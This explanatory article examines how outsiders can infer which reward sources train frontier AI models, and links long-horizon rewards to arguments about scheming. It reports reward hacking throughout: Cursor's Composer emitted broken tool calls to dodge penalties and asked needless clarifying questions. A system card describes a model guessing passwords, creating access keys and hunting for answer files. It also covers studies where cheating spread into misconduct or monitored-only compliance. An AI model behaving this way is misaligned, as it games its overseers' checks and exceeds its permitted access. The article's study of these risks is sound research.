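# How outsiders can tell which reward sources are used to train frontier AI models

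## What is the reward mix, and why would an outsider want to know it?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the most capable of them, known as frontier models, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and each error slightly changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

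A reward source is whatever produces that score, such as a program that runs tests, a second language model, a panel of paid reviewers, the customers of the finished product or a sales ledger. The reward mix is the proportions in which a developer uses these sources to train one model. Developers rarely publish it, so outsiders have to infer it. Outsiders here are people without access to the training records, such as regulators, independent researchers and corporate customers. They want to know the mix because RL strengthens whatever raises the score, including behavior that nobody wanted, and different sources can reward different unwanted behavior.

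### From a score to a change in the weights

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax on some orders, and the task is to repair the code. The AI developer puts a copy of the shop's code into an environment, a software setting in which the model can read files, edit them and run commands. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A grader then scores each rollout. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They say the grader is usually automatic, either a unit test or a language model with a list of criteria.

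A raw score does not yet tell the algorithm what to change. Many published recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula, here without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage. If two of eight attempts at the tax bug pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, as *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) notes, so a pointless detour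 in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. (Older methods compare each score with a learned prediction, so a uniform group can still change the weights.) Developers therefore look for tasks that the model passes only some of the time. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. Developers can also use dynamic sampling, which *State2State* (2026) describes as generating more groups than the update needs and keeping only the informative ones. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes replacing groups whose scores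 were all alike. Its developers tried steps of 24 problems with 16 responses each, and of 384 problems with 8 each.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that when few attempts at a hard task succeed, the update depends on the one or two that did. A single success among sixteen attempts gets an advantage of +3.87. If that attempt passed by cheating, training reinforces the cheating with that full advantage.

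### One bug, five reward sources

A closed verifier is an automatic check inside the sandbox, the sealed-off setting where training happens. For the tax bug, it runs the shop's test suite and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it misses whatever the tests leave out, so a patch that hard-codes the right tax for the ten orders in the test file scores as well as a real repair.

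A model grader is another language model that reads the patch and scores it, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. These can include whether the patch fixes the cause of the problem or only the symptom, and whether another programmer could follow it. Unit tests rarely capture these qualities, but a model grader may also give a mediocre patch a higher score if it comes with a confident explanation.

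For a preference reward, reviewers compare two patches and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices, and that model then scores new patches. *IR³* (2026) describes the score as a stand-in for user judgment and identifies its main weakness as spurious cues that raise the score without improving the work.

A live-use reward comes from what real users do or say after the deployed model acts, such as when the shop's programmer keeps the patch, deletes it or types an annoyed reply. Cursor, which makes coding software, trains its Composer model partly on such signals, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

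A real-world outcome reward is based on a result outside the sandbox. The shop deploys the patch, and the score is the fall in refund claims over the following month. The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but unrelated events such as a holiday sale might affect it. Advertising and online marketplaces already use RL on this type of result, mostly without language models. Even there, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labeled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data, and that companies confine the learning to a narrow component. Meta trains its bidding policy on logged data because mistakes in live auctions cost money.

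Live-use and real-world outcome rewards are both open-world signals, since the score depends on something the developer does not simulate. The distinction between sources can be unclear. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a reward model on production traffic to predict whether a user will react positively. This resembles a preference reward, but it counts as a live-use reward because the information comes from live use. Some methods also derive a training signal from the model's own outputs, and these self-generated rewards fall outside the five sources.

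### Proportions of what?

Developers can combine reward sources within a single training run. In *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, a router sends each rollout to the reward function for its task, and comparing results within groups puts them on a common scale. A statement such as "a tenth of the rewards came from model graders" is ambiguous because it could mean a tenth of the tasks, the rollouts, the computation or the influence on the weights.

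In a hypothetical run with 1,000 tasks, 900 are short problems with a closed verifier, each with 8 rollouts of 5,000 tokens. Another 80 are written reports that a model grader scores, each with 16 rollouts of 20,000 tokens. The last 20 are small online promotions that the developer scores by actual sales, each with 16 rollouts of 200,000 tokens. Only a fifth of the short problems produce both passes and failures. Nine in ten of the reports get different scores across rollouts, since a long rubric seldom gives 16 identical totals. For the promotions, no two rollouts of the same task produce equal sales.

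| Reward source | Tasks | Rollouts | Tokens generated | Rollouts in groups with differing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed verifier | 900 (90%) | 7,200 (82%) | 36 million (29%) | 1,440 (49%) |
| Model grader | 80 (8%) | 1,280 (15%) | 25.6 million (20%) | 1,152 (40%) |
| Real-world outcome | 20 (2%) | 320 (4%) | 64 million (51%) | 320 (11%) |

Real-world outcomes make up 2 percent or 51 percent of this run, depending on the column. Tokens generated are a fair proxy for computation, if one ignores the computation used by the graders. Influence on the weights is harder to measure. The last column counts the rollouts that carry any signal, which is a suitable measure if the algorithm gives each rollout equal weight. If it gave each token equal weight instead, the sales tasks' share would rise from 11 percent to 68 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation further distorts each source's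 influence because it discards the size of the gaps between scores, so rubric scores of 0.70 and 0.71 can produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

In practice, the computation spent on a reward source can differ from its influence on the model. *Train Less, Learn More* attributes a substantial portion of training computation to tasks whose rollouts all earn the same score. A reward source can also shape a model without supplying any RL reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, reports that the developers used predictions of user reactions to help rank candidate answers and select good examples for further training. They decided against using those predictions as a direct RL reward.

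Outsiders' evidence also relates to different measures of the mix. A purchase of environments is evidence about the number of tasks, an estimate of chip use about computation, and a habit in the released model about influence. Two clues can therefore suggest very different proportions and both be right.

### The argument about long-run goals

In everyday testing, outsiders can use the reward mix to decide which faults to look for, such as special-casing of tests under closed verifiers or flattery under rewards that depend on people's approval. The larger worry is scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned with its developers' wishes in order to keep power or preserve its own goals.

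Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a model called Alex, first on prediction and imitation and then with RL on a wide range of tasks. One task is giving business advice, which is rewarded partly for how sensible it sounds to evaluators and partly for its results when people follow it. Evaluators make mistakes, so deception sometimes earns more reward than honesty, and a model that understands its situation can learn to play what Cotra calls the training game. This happens in the lab too, but deployment gives the model's actions a wider reach. Rewards then depend on results such as profits or discoveries, and the ways to raise them include doctoring records and coercing the people who give the reward. Cotra's conclusion depends on stated assumptions, including that companies race ahead and take only the most obvious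 precautions.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that a schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of time whose consequences training actively pushes the model to care about. The reward mix bears most directly on this requirement. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such a goal at least somewhat more likely. A model that RL has scored on results a month later will have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, which is part of what a schemer would need. Carlsmith also has an intuition that such a model might slide from caring about a year to caring about the indefinite future, but admits to having no good justification for it. The main objection, which Carlsmith also raises, is that training applies no direct pressure to care about anything after the episode, however long it is, and penalizes a model that gives up reward within the episode for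 something later. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 25 percent that a goal-directed, somewhat better than human model, trained by baseline methods on long real-world tasks, would be scheming.

Later writers have described training as a selection process that strengthens any motivation leading to high-scoring behavior. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes scoring well among the goals an AI might develop, along with goals that merely correlated with scoring well in training, such as acquiring knowledge, power or resources. These goals can produce the same behavior on the training tasks, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

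This argument is about time horizons, not open-world signals as such. A thumbs-up ten seconds after an answer is a live-use reward with a very short horizon, while a simulated business that runs for a simulated year can have a closed verifier at the end. Carlsmith also doubts that developers will often wait a year to reward a model on profit. They may instead reward it immediately, based on somebody's judgment of whether its conduct will lead to profit. Such judgments are noisy, and Carlsmith suspects that the noise makes it easier to instill the wrong long-term goal. The risky reward would then come from a human rater or a model grader, and an outsider who searched only for sales data would miss it.

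Skeptics can point out that even training on sandboxed checks can make models misbehave. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), a small open model's rate of cheating on one set of new tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent after training in coding environments with exploitable tests. In *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the cheating spread into wider misconduct, while models trained on a patched version of the same problems came out less misaligned. So a mix made up wholly of closed verifiers doesn't guarantee good behavior, and how easily a model can exploit the score may matter more than where the score comes from.

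Real users might even expose cheating that a test misses. Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking, raising the score without doing the intended work, is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is harder to get away with because people who need working code notice when they do not get it. That is plausible for a broken checkout page, but much less so for flattery, which the user may enjoy. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or good night, so a model trained to predict their reactions learns to favor pleasantries.

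*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an essay from late 2025, raises a different objection. It notes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 could reason at length, knew a good deal about AI training and sometimes cheated, yet showed no scheming in their written reasoning in ordinary training environments. The essay's explanation is that RL adds little information compared with pretraining, and most of what it adds is tricks for particular subjects, so the model's reasoning stays close to a mostly benign human pattern. The author's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first models able to speed up safety research tenfold fell from about 25 to about 15 percent. One reader replied that the models had not yet worked over long enough horizons for the problem to appear. The two explanations imply different results from longer-horizon training, so evidence from models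 trained on short tasks cannot show which is right.

Experiments on parts of this chain show that models trained on exploitable rewards learn to cheat and that the cheating can spread. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) tested a later link by implanting a long-run goal in a model and then training it with RL that did not reward scheming. The training made the model far more likely to follow the rules only when monitored, an effect mostly absent in a control model without that goal. None of these experiments tests whether rewarding a model for long-run results in the world would create such a goal. That step would make the share of real-world outcome rewards so important, but it is still supported only by argument.

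### Indicators and likelihood ratios

An indicator is something an outsider can observe that is more likely under some reward mixes than others. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis about the mix is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

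Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Take the hypothesis that a developer trains a certain model on live-use rewards, and suppose an outsider starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The developer advertises a job turning user feedback into training signals. If 60 percent of developers who train on live use would post such an advertisement, and 20 percent of the others would too, the ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. Had the outsider searched and found no advertisement, the ratio would have been 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half, and the probability would have dropped to about 11 percent. (The figures are invented.)

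Three questions help an outsider estimate the ratio. The first is whether the indicator depends on the mix. If developers would post the advertisement just as often whatever rewards they used, the ratio is 1 and the advertisement is not evidence about the mix. The second is whether the indicator also has other causes. A company may want the same engineer to improve its product surveys, and every such innocent explanation lowers the ratio by raising its denominator. The third is whether a developer can fake or hide the indicator. Developers can easily word an advertisement vaguely or leave it unpublished. If half of the live-use developers who would have advertised did not, and everyone else behaved as before, the ratio for a published advertisement would fall from 3 to 1.5, and an outsider would learn almost nothing from finding no advertisement.

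## Which developers train on live use, and how would anyone know?

At least two developers have said publicly that they turned users' reactions into rewards: Cursor, for its coding models, and OpenAI, for a 2025 update to its GPT-4o chat model. Other large developers have hinted at the practice or said nothing about it. Announcements of "continual learning" are hard to interpret because the term covers several practices, and a company can truthfully use it without taking any reward from its users.

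### Four practices under one name

Suppose the programmer at the online shop deletes the model's patch for the tax bug and types, "No, this breaks refunds." How the developer uses that feedback, if at all, depends on its training practice.

| Practice | What the developer does with the reply | Do the weights change? | Is the user a reward source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Saves a note ("check refunds") and adds it to the model's input next time | No | No |
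| Periodic retraining on logs | Adds the conversation to the text that a later model learns to predict | Yes, in the later model | No |
| Training on feedback in batches | Scores the patch as a failure, pools the score with many others and uses them in a later training run | Yes, after weeks or months | Yes |
| Near-continuous RL | Scores the patch and updates the deployed model | Yes, within hours | Yes |

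Stored memory can let a model bring up refunds a week after a programmer mentioned them, without changing the weights that all customers share. This is easy to mistake for training. Retraining on logs does change the weights, but the later model learns to predict a bad patch as well as the complaint about it, with no score to indicate whether either is worth repeating.

Some recent methods don't fit neatly into any of these rows. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model the user's reply, works out how the model would have answered in hindsight, and trains it to answer that way without seeing the reply. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved instruction following without a reward model or preference labels. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that real interactions rarely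 come with a numerical reward. Its method has the model extract lessons from its deployment records, then trains those lessons into the weights. Both methods use interactions with users to train the model, but neither needs a live-use reward, so a developer could train heavily on deployment data without changing its reward mix.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

On March 26, 2026, Jackson and colleagues published their account of live training at Cursor. Cursor had first used the technique on Tab, its model for completing code as a programmer types, and then applied it to Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks.

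Composer's main training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues explain that the user is the weak point of a simulation, because a person is much harder to imitate than the computer they are directing. Imitating the computer can also fail. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. Live training avoids both problems because the sessions are real.

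In each cycle, software on the programmer's machine records how the programmer responds to the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint on a set of evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the evaluations show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

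Cursor updates its model this quickly because RL works best on-policy, meaning that the model being updated is the same one that produced the data. If Cursor waited a month, the data would come from an older version of the model, and Jackson and colleagues say this would make training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test, Cursor gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Persistence of the model's edits in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response latency fell by 10.3 percent.

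These figures are good evidence that the loop can change a production model in the intended direction, but much weaker evidence that the code got better. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. Two of the three measures are close to what Cursor was training for, because part of the reward comes from the model's edits and users' responses to them. Neither of those two measures counts bugs that surface months later. Faster answers may also have put users in a better mood. And a model can get more of its edits to persist by attempting only safe ones, and Composer did something close to that.

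### Two reward hacks

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Discarded examples don't change the weights, so Cursor never rewarded the broken calls directly. Probably, training made each ordinary failed attempt on a hard task less likely, which shifted probability to behaviors that were never penalized, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

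In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function kept favoring more of them no matter how many the model was already asking. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

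These examples only partly support Cursor's argument that live users make cheating harder to get away with. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed that nothing worked, but Cursor was discarding that example. Users can expose a cheat only if their reaction affects the score, and that reaction can be lost at any step in between.

### Why one attempt is hard to learn from

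GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, but a real programmer asks once, and by the next request the code has changed. With nothing to compare the attempt against, the developer has to compare its score with an expectation instead:

$$A = R - b(x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the attempt and $b(x)$ is the reward the developer would expect in situation $x$. Suppose programmers keep 95 percent of patches for an easy kind of request and 30 percent for a hard kind. With accurate expectations, a kept patch earns an advantage of +0.05 on the easy request and +0.70 on the hard one. A developer who knew only an overall average of 60 percent would give both patches +0.40, which is too high for the easy request and too low for the hard one because it ignores difficulty. These errors cancel out only over many examples. Jackson and colleagues do not give Cursor's formula, but they say that the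 objective is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress.

The reply can also be hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may imply several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any lasting change. "No, this breaks refunds" could mean that the tax logic is wrong, that the model should have run more tests, or that the refund code was already broken.

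If a tenth of conversations contain a dissatisfied follow-up, a company would need roughly 140,000 conversations in each arm of a test to detect a 3.13 percent relative fall in that rate, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. That test would show only that one version is better than another. Finding out which of many behaviors to change would take more conversations.

So live RL best suits products with heavy traffic and many similar requests. The software is less of an obstacle. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for a Cursor-style loop, which takes in requests, responses and accept-or-reject feedback and delivers updated weights. A developer could build such a loop even if it has said nothing about live training.

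Cursor expects the signal to change as tasks get longer. At present Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works in the background for many hours will get feedback less often, but the user will be judging finished work, which Jackson and colleagues expect to make the feedback "crisper". They don't mention that a single verdict on hundreds of steps gives little information about which step was wrong, or that when a task lasts longer than the five-hour cycle, the verdict will apply to a checkpoint that Cursor has already replaced. Longer tasks would also lengthen the horizon of the reward, which is the property that matters in the argument about long-run goals.

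### Cursor after the SpaceX purchase

Cursor began a partnership in April 2026 with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that makes the Grok models. Cursor (2026) says SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on August 14. The product became Grok Build at the end of November, but *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and to the user.

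The training accounts published since March describe methods other than training on live use. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, reports training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as were used for Composer 2. In one type of task, the model has to rebuild a feature that another agent has deleted, and the existing tests supply the reward. Cursor also inserted short written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong, then trained it to behave without the hints as it would with them.

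Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the first model that the two companies built for more than software engineering. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of how developers and agents work together, which counts as retraining on logs. The RL used difficult problems in constructed environments, where engineers specified how to verify a solution. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists the next model's RL tasks, which covered knowledge work, coding, computer-aided design and other fields. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a longer RL run, weighted toward problems that take many hours. None of these accounts mentions rewards from live use.

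The omission is only weak evidence that the loop has stopped. A launch announcement describes what happened before the launch, whereas Cursor's loop runs on a model that people are already using. In December 2026 the model's product page, *Composer*, still linked to the March account and described the method in the present tense, although a company might leave an old link in place.

The loop may suit Composer better than Grok, because Cursor offers Composer only inside its own software, where it can record whether an edit survives. SpaceXAI also sells Grok 4.6 through an API and through resellers, and much of what those users do with an answer happens in software that SpaceXAI does not control. It could still train on data from Grok Build users alone. The loop was running in March 2026, but its current status is unknown, and neither company has announced that it extends to Grok.

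In the same period, The Information published *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, about the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing. Even proof that confidential data had reached a training set would not show that anyone had used it to compute a reward, though outsiders could easily confuse the two.

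### What the other large developers have said

In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the GPT-4o update it had just withdrawn. It trained on this feedback in batches. The admission shows that a leading developer was willing to use such a reward in a flagship product, but not how much weight the same reward has in OpenAI's models of late 2026.

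For SpaceXAI, the joint announcement of Grok 4.5 confirms training on interaction logs, one step short of a live-use reward.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a hint in August 2025 when he spoke of having "some evidence" about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts his remark with the view that the problem will take years to solve. The remark could refer to any of the four practices, or to a research result that never reached a product, so it should barely change an outsider's estimate of Anthropic's mix of reward sources.

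Meta comes closest to a denial, since its *CharacterFlywheel* team decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct RL reward. That decision covers only one family of chat models. There is no clear public statement either way about Google's Gemini models, and none of the five companies appears to have ruled out live-use rewards altogether.

Terms of use can show that a company is allowed to train on conversations, but the same permission covers training on saved logs and training on rewards from live use. A developer's silence is also hard to interpret, because one that used live rewards might say nothing to avoid alarming customers or helping competitors, and one that didn't would have little reason to say so.

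### Will learning have to move into deployment?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that the next big breakthrough will be AIs that learn on the job (Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*). If he is right, developers that do not train on live use today will soon have strong reasons to start.

Patel describes developers as betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skill, but objects that the tasks must also be repeatable. Using a computer to order a product is easy to check, yet models had improved at it more slowly than at coding, which Patel attributes partly to the difficulty of practice. A thousand copies of a model can work on identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but they can't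 build an imitation election or a startup that can be reset. Elections and startups take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun them to see which decision mattered.

Patel argues that the information needed for such work appears only in deployment. Patel estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a lab's computation goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. What the model learns in deployment has to go into its weights, because saving everything in its working context takes memory that grows with every token.

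But weight updates need far more data than learning within a conversation, which Patel concedes is a serious obstacle. Cursor's Tab model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits users accept. No single company's sessions would supply comparable data.

Patel also presents the opposing view, that developers pay for inefficient training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, while models keep getting better at learning within a session. If an employee needs six months to become useful, a model might one day hold six months of experience in its context and never need new weights. A reader commenting on an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast post argued that models' shortcomings in learning from experience are differences of degree, and that both models and RL methods are improving. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close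 we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that RL already generalizes beyond its training tasks in practice. Millidge also thought that progress could stall if such generalization proved very hard and continual learning stayed unsolved.

For Grok 4.5, groups of AI agents built some training environments that Cursor says would have taken hundreds of engineers months. If simulated workplaces come to require that little human work, developers can cover more of the economy before they need real users. They would still struggle with tasks whose outcome depends on how other people respond over a year. Another reader at Dwarkesh Podcast proposed a useful test: whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster once deployed, without further training. If they clearly do, that would considerably weaken Patel's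 case.

Even if Patel is right, users may not become a large reward source. The method Patel favors trains the model to imitate what it would have done if it had already had the whole session's experience. Like the hindsight method above, it needs no score. Patel imagines that in late 2027, a user will give a week of the model's work a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the system will train the model on the lessons from that week if the rating is a thumbs-up. The user would then choose which sessions are used for training, but most of the training signal would come from the model itself.

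### Signs that an outsider can watch

Frequent checkpoints are the most distinctive sign of near-continuous RL, since on-policy training gives a developer a reason to replace the model several times a day. The model's name may stay the same, so an outsider has to detect the change by sending the same prompts every few hours and comparing the answers. Even a proven change of weights doesn't prove that the developer trains on live use. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks told Sequoia Capital that when Composer 2 was trained in simulated sessions, each step produced new weights within 5 to 15 minutes. A developer could release such checkpoints often without using any rewards from users. Rare checkpoints are evidence only against near-continuous RL, because a model that changes twice a year can still have been trained on months of user feedback.

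Unannounced changes in behavior are easier to notice but harder to interpret. An attentive customer might have spotted Composer's drift toward clarifying questions, for example. But a developer can produce the same effect by editing the hidden instructions sent with each request, changing the harness, or sending some requests to a cheaper model. Under a setting such as Auto, the user may be talking to a different model altogether. A change that builds over several days fits live training somewhat better than a sudden jump does, although a gradual rollout of new instructions would look similar across a group of users.

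A feedback button is almost no evidence that a developer trains on live use. As an invented example, suppose 95 percent of developers that train on live use have a thumbs-up button, and so do 90 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so an outsider who put the chance that a developer trains on live use at 20 percent would raise it to only 21 percent after seeing the button. Companies also use the buttons to find bugs and decide what to fix. A request to choose between two answers is slightly stronger evidence, because it gives the developer a comparison, which a single live attempt does not. But the developer may only be testing a new version before release.

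Telemetry, the automatic recording of what users do, varies in its value for training. A count of daily users has little value, but a record of whether a particular edit is still in the code an hour later, linked to the conversation and checkpoint that produced it, is the kind of data required for a live reward. Product teams want the same record for A/B tests, though, and two of the measures that Cursor reported are ones any product manager might track. Grok Build also offers models from Anthropic and Google, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), so its makers have reason to compare how users respond to different models even if they don't train on any of the data.

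Commercial behavior might reveal more. Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects developers that learn mainly from deployment to offer discounts to customers who let them train on difficult work, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. They would also release models sooner, since they can't learn from customers while a model is only used internally. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. The four-month delay suggests that learning from the public was not yet central to its training, though safety concerns could have outweighed even a large benefit. Neither discounts nor early releases point to rewards in particular, since a developer might offer discounts just to obtain logs, or release a model early because of competition.

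A large customer could also try to change the model's behavior. Suppose a company with 5,000 programmers rejects every patch that contains a certain harmless style of comment, and a second company that doesn't reject them checks whether the model stops writing such comments. If the style disappeared at the second company within days, and the experiment worked again with a different style, stored memory could not explain the result, because the first company's notes would not reach the second. Retraining on logs would also be unlikely to work that quickly. A failed experiment would be much weaker evidence, because Cursor draws on billions of tokens in each cycle and the reactions of 5,000 people might be too few to change the model.

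## What do official documents say about where rewards come from?

The official documents for the leading closed models do not state the mix of reward sources used in training, and neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish it. Some documents still reveal a good deal about individual reward sources, usually in chapters on other topics. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to publish more. DeepSeek, for example, has published counts of some of its training tasks by category.

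### The training sections of system cards

A system card is a report, mostly about safety tests, that a developer publishes alongside a new model. It usually opens with a short account of the training, but this is often the least useful part for identifying reward sources.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Its training section lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then mentions post-training, but not graders, environments or users. A separate paragraph states that crowd workers help with "preference selection", among other things, but doesn't specify whether their preferences are used as a reward or only to test the finished model.

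Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has almost the same two passages. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the training section of the November card either. But Anthropic also states that its recent models each trained on a different mix of environments, so the similar wording is no evidence about the mix.

Older cards were more specific. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named data-labeling services, paid contractors and Claude users who had opted in to training. "Public and private datasets" could cover all of these, so the shorter list doesn't mean Anthropic has dropped any of them.

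The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the model learned through RL to reason, try different strategies and recognize its mistakes, but it doesn't identify what produced the reward scores. In the card's overview, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", again without describing the graders. A later chapter explains that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in the material a model reads. Some of the reward presumably depended on resisting the attack while still finishing the task, but either a program or a model grader could have judged that.

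Google was more explicit about users in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro. It listed people's interactions with the model as training data, along with data from other Google products, but didn't connect the user data to a reward. It also mentioned RL on reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Theorem proving suggests closed verifiers, because a computer can check a formal proof. The card predates Gemini 4.

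### What the safety chapters reveal

Anthropic's alignment chapter is much more informative, because Anthropic reviewed the RL run for signs of cheating. In the review, Anthropic mentions environments for mathematics, coding, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic also explains that the grader a model reasons about may be a language model or a deterministic reward. So both model graders and closed verifiers very likely scored parts of the run.

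In a small fraction of the training mix, a flaw in the computer-use environments left the model at a login screen without a password. Attempts that guessed common passwords, or created new access keys to get past the screen, earned more reward than other attempts. Elsewhere the model searched for files containing the answers. A person watching the screen would probably have objected to both behaviors, which suggests that the score came from an automatic check or from a model grader that saw only the result.

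Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment and flagged around half for encouraging hacking or leaving an opening for it. It doesn't say how many environments there were, how many tasks each contained or how much of the RL they took up. In a large family of coding environments, by contrast, the model was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes. Either figure alone would give a very misleading picture of the run.

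The card also comes close to revealing a proportion. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to flag episodes in which the model used or searched for credentials it should not have had. On a fixed set of environments dating back to the earliest models in the comparison, it flagged no episodes. Over the full training mix it flagged 0.43 percent. Nearly all the flagged episodes must therefore have come from environments outside the fixed set. If those environments supplied a share $s$ of all episodes and the classifier flagged a fraction $r$ of their episodes, then

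$$s \times r \approx 0.0043$$

The other environments could have supplied 5 percent of the episodes, with 8.6 percent of those flagged, or 50 percent, with 0.86 percent flagged. If Anthropic had published the flagged rate for those environments alone, an outsider could have worked out their share of the episodes.

The fixed set shows that Anthropic reuses environments from one model to the next. Anthropic's account of why it missed the hacks also suggests this, because it had tested some environments against older, weaker models and had not audited them again after improving its checks. So what outsiders learn about one Claude model probably applies in part to its successor.

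Developers also edit these documents after publication. OpenAI changed the Astra card several times in September 2026. In one of those changes, it explained which alignment tests it had built after training and how another test related to the training. Saving dated copies helps anyone who tracks cards over time.

### DeepSeek's list of tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a table of the model's agent tasks, in which it uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The shares below are calculated from the counts in that table, and the last column is based on the paper's descriptions of each category.

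| Category | Tasks | Share | Environment | Prompts | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real | Synthetic | Known answers, plus a model grader for some tasks |
| Coding | 24,667 | 29% | Real | Taken from the internet | Software tests |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real | Taken from the internet | Fixed rules applied to the result |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthetic | Synthetic | A checking function written in Python |

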